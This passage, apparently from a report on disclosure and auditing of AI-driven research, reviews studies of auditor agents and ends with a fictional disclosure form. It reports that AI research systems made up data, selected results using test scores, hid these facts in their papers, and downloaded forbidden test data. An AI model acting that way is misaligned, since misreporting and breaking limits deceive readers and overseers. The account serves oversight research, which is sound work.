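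| Flaw | Caught from paper alone | False alarms from paper alone | Caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable test data | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Letting test data into training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Choosing a misleading measure | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

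The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it had the logs and code.

That is a large improvement, but the auditor would still raise many false alarms if flaws were rarer than in the test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers have a particular flaw. With logs and code, the auditor would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag about 270 of the other 900, so 22% of the papers it flagged would have the flaw. With the paper alone, about 11% would, barely better than the 10% expected from flagging papers at random.

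The test may also exaggerate the value of logs. Some flaws were rare in the systems' real output, so Luo and colleagues planted them. To create examples of test data leaking into training, they changed the code and edited the logs to match. An auditor with only the paper may have had no sign of the flaw to find, and a planted mistake may leave more obvious signs in a log than a real one. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the logs from that of the code.

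Other experiments in the same study found problems that the researchers hadn't planted and that a paper can hide. In one, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test data, so even an excellent program should have scored only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs. In those three runs and two others, it had used only part of the data or made up its own, and some of the papers didn't mention this.

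In another experiment, each system chose the best of five candidate projects. The researchers then swapped the test scores so that the project with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 never chose that project before the swap, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. It was using the test scores to choose, and a reader who sees only the winning project can't detect this.

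Stronger evidence comes from a system designed for auditing. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every query, result and code version in an organised record. Separate audit agents can search the record and rerun parts of the analysis. To test them, the researchers took 50 claims from the system's work on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different sets of altered claims.

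An auditor using GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 score of 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. F1 combines the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged with the share of flagged claims that were altered, and a perfect score is 1. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor probably flagged very few when it had only the report.

The same test on records from Kosmos and an ordinary coding agent showed that a complete log doesn't ensure that auditors catch alterations. In Kosmos's record, one altered claim inflated a dataset's coverage from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true number. In the coding agent's record, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate its model. The evidence was in the record, but it was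 scattered across separate experiments.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations. Four had the paper and its code, and the other four also had the full record and an audit agent. The first group reported 21 problems, of which one matched a planted error. The second reported 33, of which 14 matched. The difference is large even for such small groups, but it could be due to the record, the audit agent or both. Some of the unmatched problems may also have been real errors.

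In the most convincing example, which wasn't planted, an audit agent discovered that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data for the protein task, although the researchers had told it not to. The researchers could see from the record which round this had happened in. They restored the version saved at the end of the fifth round, tightened the restrictions and repeated the later work. Without the record, they might have published an inflated score or had to discard the entire project.

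### Objections to fuller disclosure

#### Trade secrets

Companies can reasonably object that disclosing prompts and logs would help their competitors. That objection doesn't apply to counts of problems, runs and tokens, and AGMAI calls for only a summary of the model's reasoning.

Companies could release the rest in tiers. Everyone would see a short form and a list of runs. Referees would see the prompts and the code after promising confidentiality, and an independent auditor would see the full logs and the records of computing use. The company and the auditor would agree beforehand on questions such as how many runs the company started and whether any message from its staff contained a mathematical idea. The auditor would then publish the answers and anything it could not verify. The company could ask the auditor to remove a trade secret but could not change an answer.

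This has some precedent. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the organisers of First Proof required access and transparency from companies that wanted to enter its second round. But a confidential audit requires readers to trust the auditor, which is harder if the company chose and paid the auditor. A journal or professional society could appoint the auditor instead.

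#### Misuse

Some logs could help people cause harm. This is rarely a concern in mathematics, but a log from a search for toxic compounds or software vulnerabilities might be dangerous even if the search failed, because it would show which approaches to skip. That danger is a good reason to restrict the log, but not to withhold the number of attempts or the error rate of the test. If a company considers even the finding too dangerous to publish, outsiders have little reason to believe the claim until qualified people have examined it in private.

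#### The cost of keeping records

Recording a run takes little code or storage. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi added about 30 lines to each of two open-source harnesses to save the main facts about every run automatically. At about four characters per token, the full text of the 130 billion output tokens that OpenAI reported for Navier–Stokes would take up about 520 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

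People's time is the larger burden, because somebody has to remove customers' data, explain the files and answer questions. Small projects could reasonably publish the short form, keep the full log for several years and supply it if somebody raises a specific doubt.

#### Too much to read

Those 130 billion tokens amount to nearly 100 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 700 years to read them. But many questions don't require reading everything. Software can count the runs in a log or list every message a person sent. An auditor can also read a random sample. If 1% of the agents broke a rule, a sample of 300 agents would have a 95% chance of including at least one that did.

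AI auditors can read much more than human auditors, but Queen and colleagues' results suggest that they need an organised record. Each claim in a report should link to the run, data and code behind it. A company may publish all its records, but if the archive is enormous and unsorted, readers may still miss an important omission from the report.

#### Figures chosen to flatter

A company can also choose which true figures to publish. Queen and colleagues provide a mild example. Their abstract says scientists who used audit agents found "14x more valid errors", while their introduction gives a ratio of nine. Both are correct. The group with audit agents found 14 times as many planted errors per person, but it also reported 1.6 times as many problems in total, so the share of its reports that matched a planted error was nine times as high.

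A standard form helps because it requires everyone to report the same figures, including the totals used to calculate each ratio. Companies could still make their results look better by adding easy problems, so readers need an expert in the field to judge how hard the problems were, even if companies registered them in advance.

### A disclosure form for an imaginary claim

The form below covers a fictional discovery in battery chemistry, a field where no proof assistant can verify the claim. An additive is a substance manufacturers mix into a battery cell in small amounts.

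| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Additive K-19 lets one design of lithium-ion cell last 15% more charge cycles (95% confidence interval 9% to 21%) |
| Limits | One cell design, tested at room temperature only |
| Novelty | Two chemists searched patents and journals on 2 November and found K-19 used in plastics but not in batteries |
| Model | Internal model, version of 1 September; training data end in March |
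| Harness | Coordinator with sub-agents, simulation software and web access; no memory between runs |
| Agents | 24 at peak, 180 in total, including sub-agents |
| Help before the run | Chemists chose the problem and named three promising families of additive; full prompt attached |
| Help during the run | One message, telling the system to avoid compounds that contain fluorine |
| Problem pool | Five battery problems, registered on 1 September; one success |
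| Runs | Two per problem; the other run on this problem crashed and counts as a failure |
| Search space | 12,400 compounds on sale |
| Candidates | 900 simulated, 40 tested in the laboratory, three retested |
| Selection rule | Highest simulated scores, after chemists removed hazardous compounds |
| Checker | A hit lasts at least 10% longer than an untreated cell; 2 of 60 untreated cells also passed |
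| Hits | 6 of the system's 40 compounds, against 1 of 40 picked at random from the same list and tested blind |
| Retest | K-19 gained 24% in the first test and 15% in new cells; the other two gained 3% and lost 1% |
| Compute | 310 million output and 24 billion input tokens, of which 21 billion cached; 1.5 billion output tokens for all five problems |
| Time | 61 hours of computing and 14 weeks of laboratory work |
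| Money | $120,000 for this problem, $530,000 for all five, including laboratory tests and staff |
| Withheld | General instructions to the agents |
| Audit | An outside auditor read those instructions and matched the list of runs to the token bills |

A reader of this form can tell that the additive probably works. The gain shrank from 24% to 15% in the retest, as expected for a candidate chosen for its high score. But the interval for the 15% gain is well above zero, and would still be after allowing for the two other retested compounds.

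The evidence that the system is good at finding additives is much weaker. Its hit rate was six times that of random selection, but if the system were no better than random, a difference this large in either direction would arise about 11% of the time. The checker also passes about 3% of untreated cells, so one of the six hits may be false. One success on five problems is consistent with a true success rate from about 0.5% to 72%. A headline could truthfully give the cost of the discovery as $120,000, but a company seeking another should expect to spend at least $530,000.
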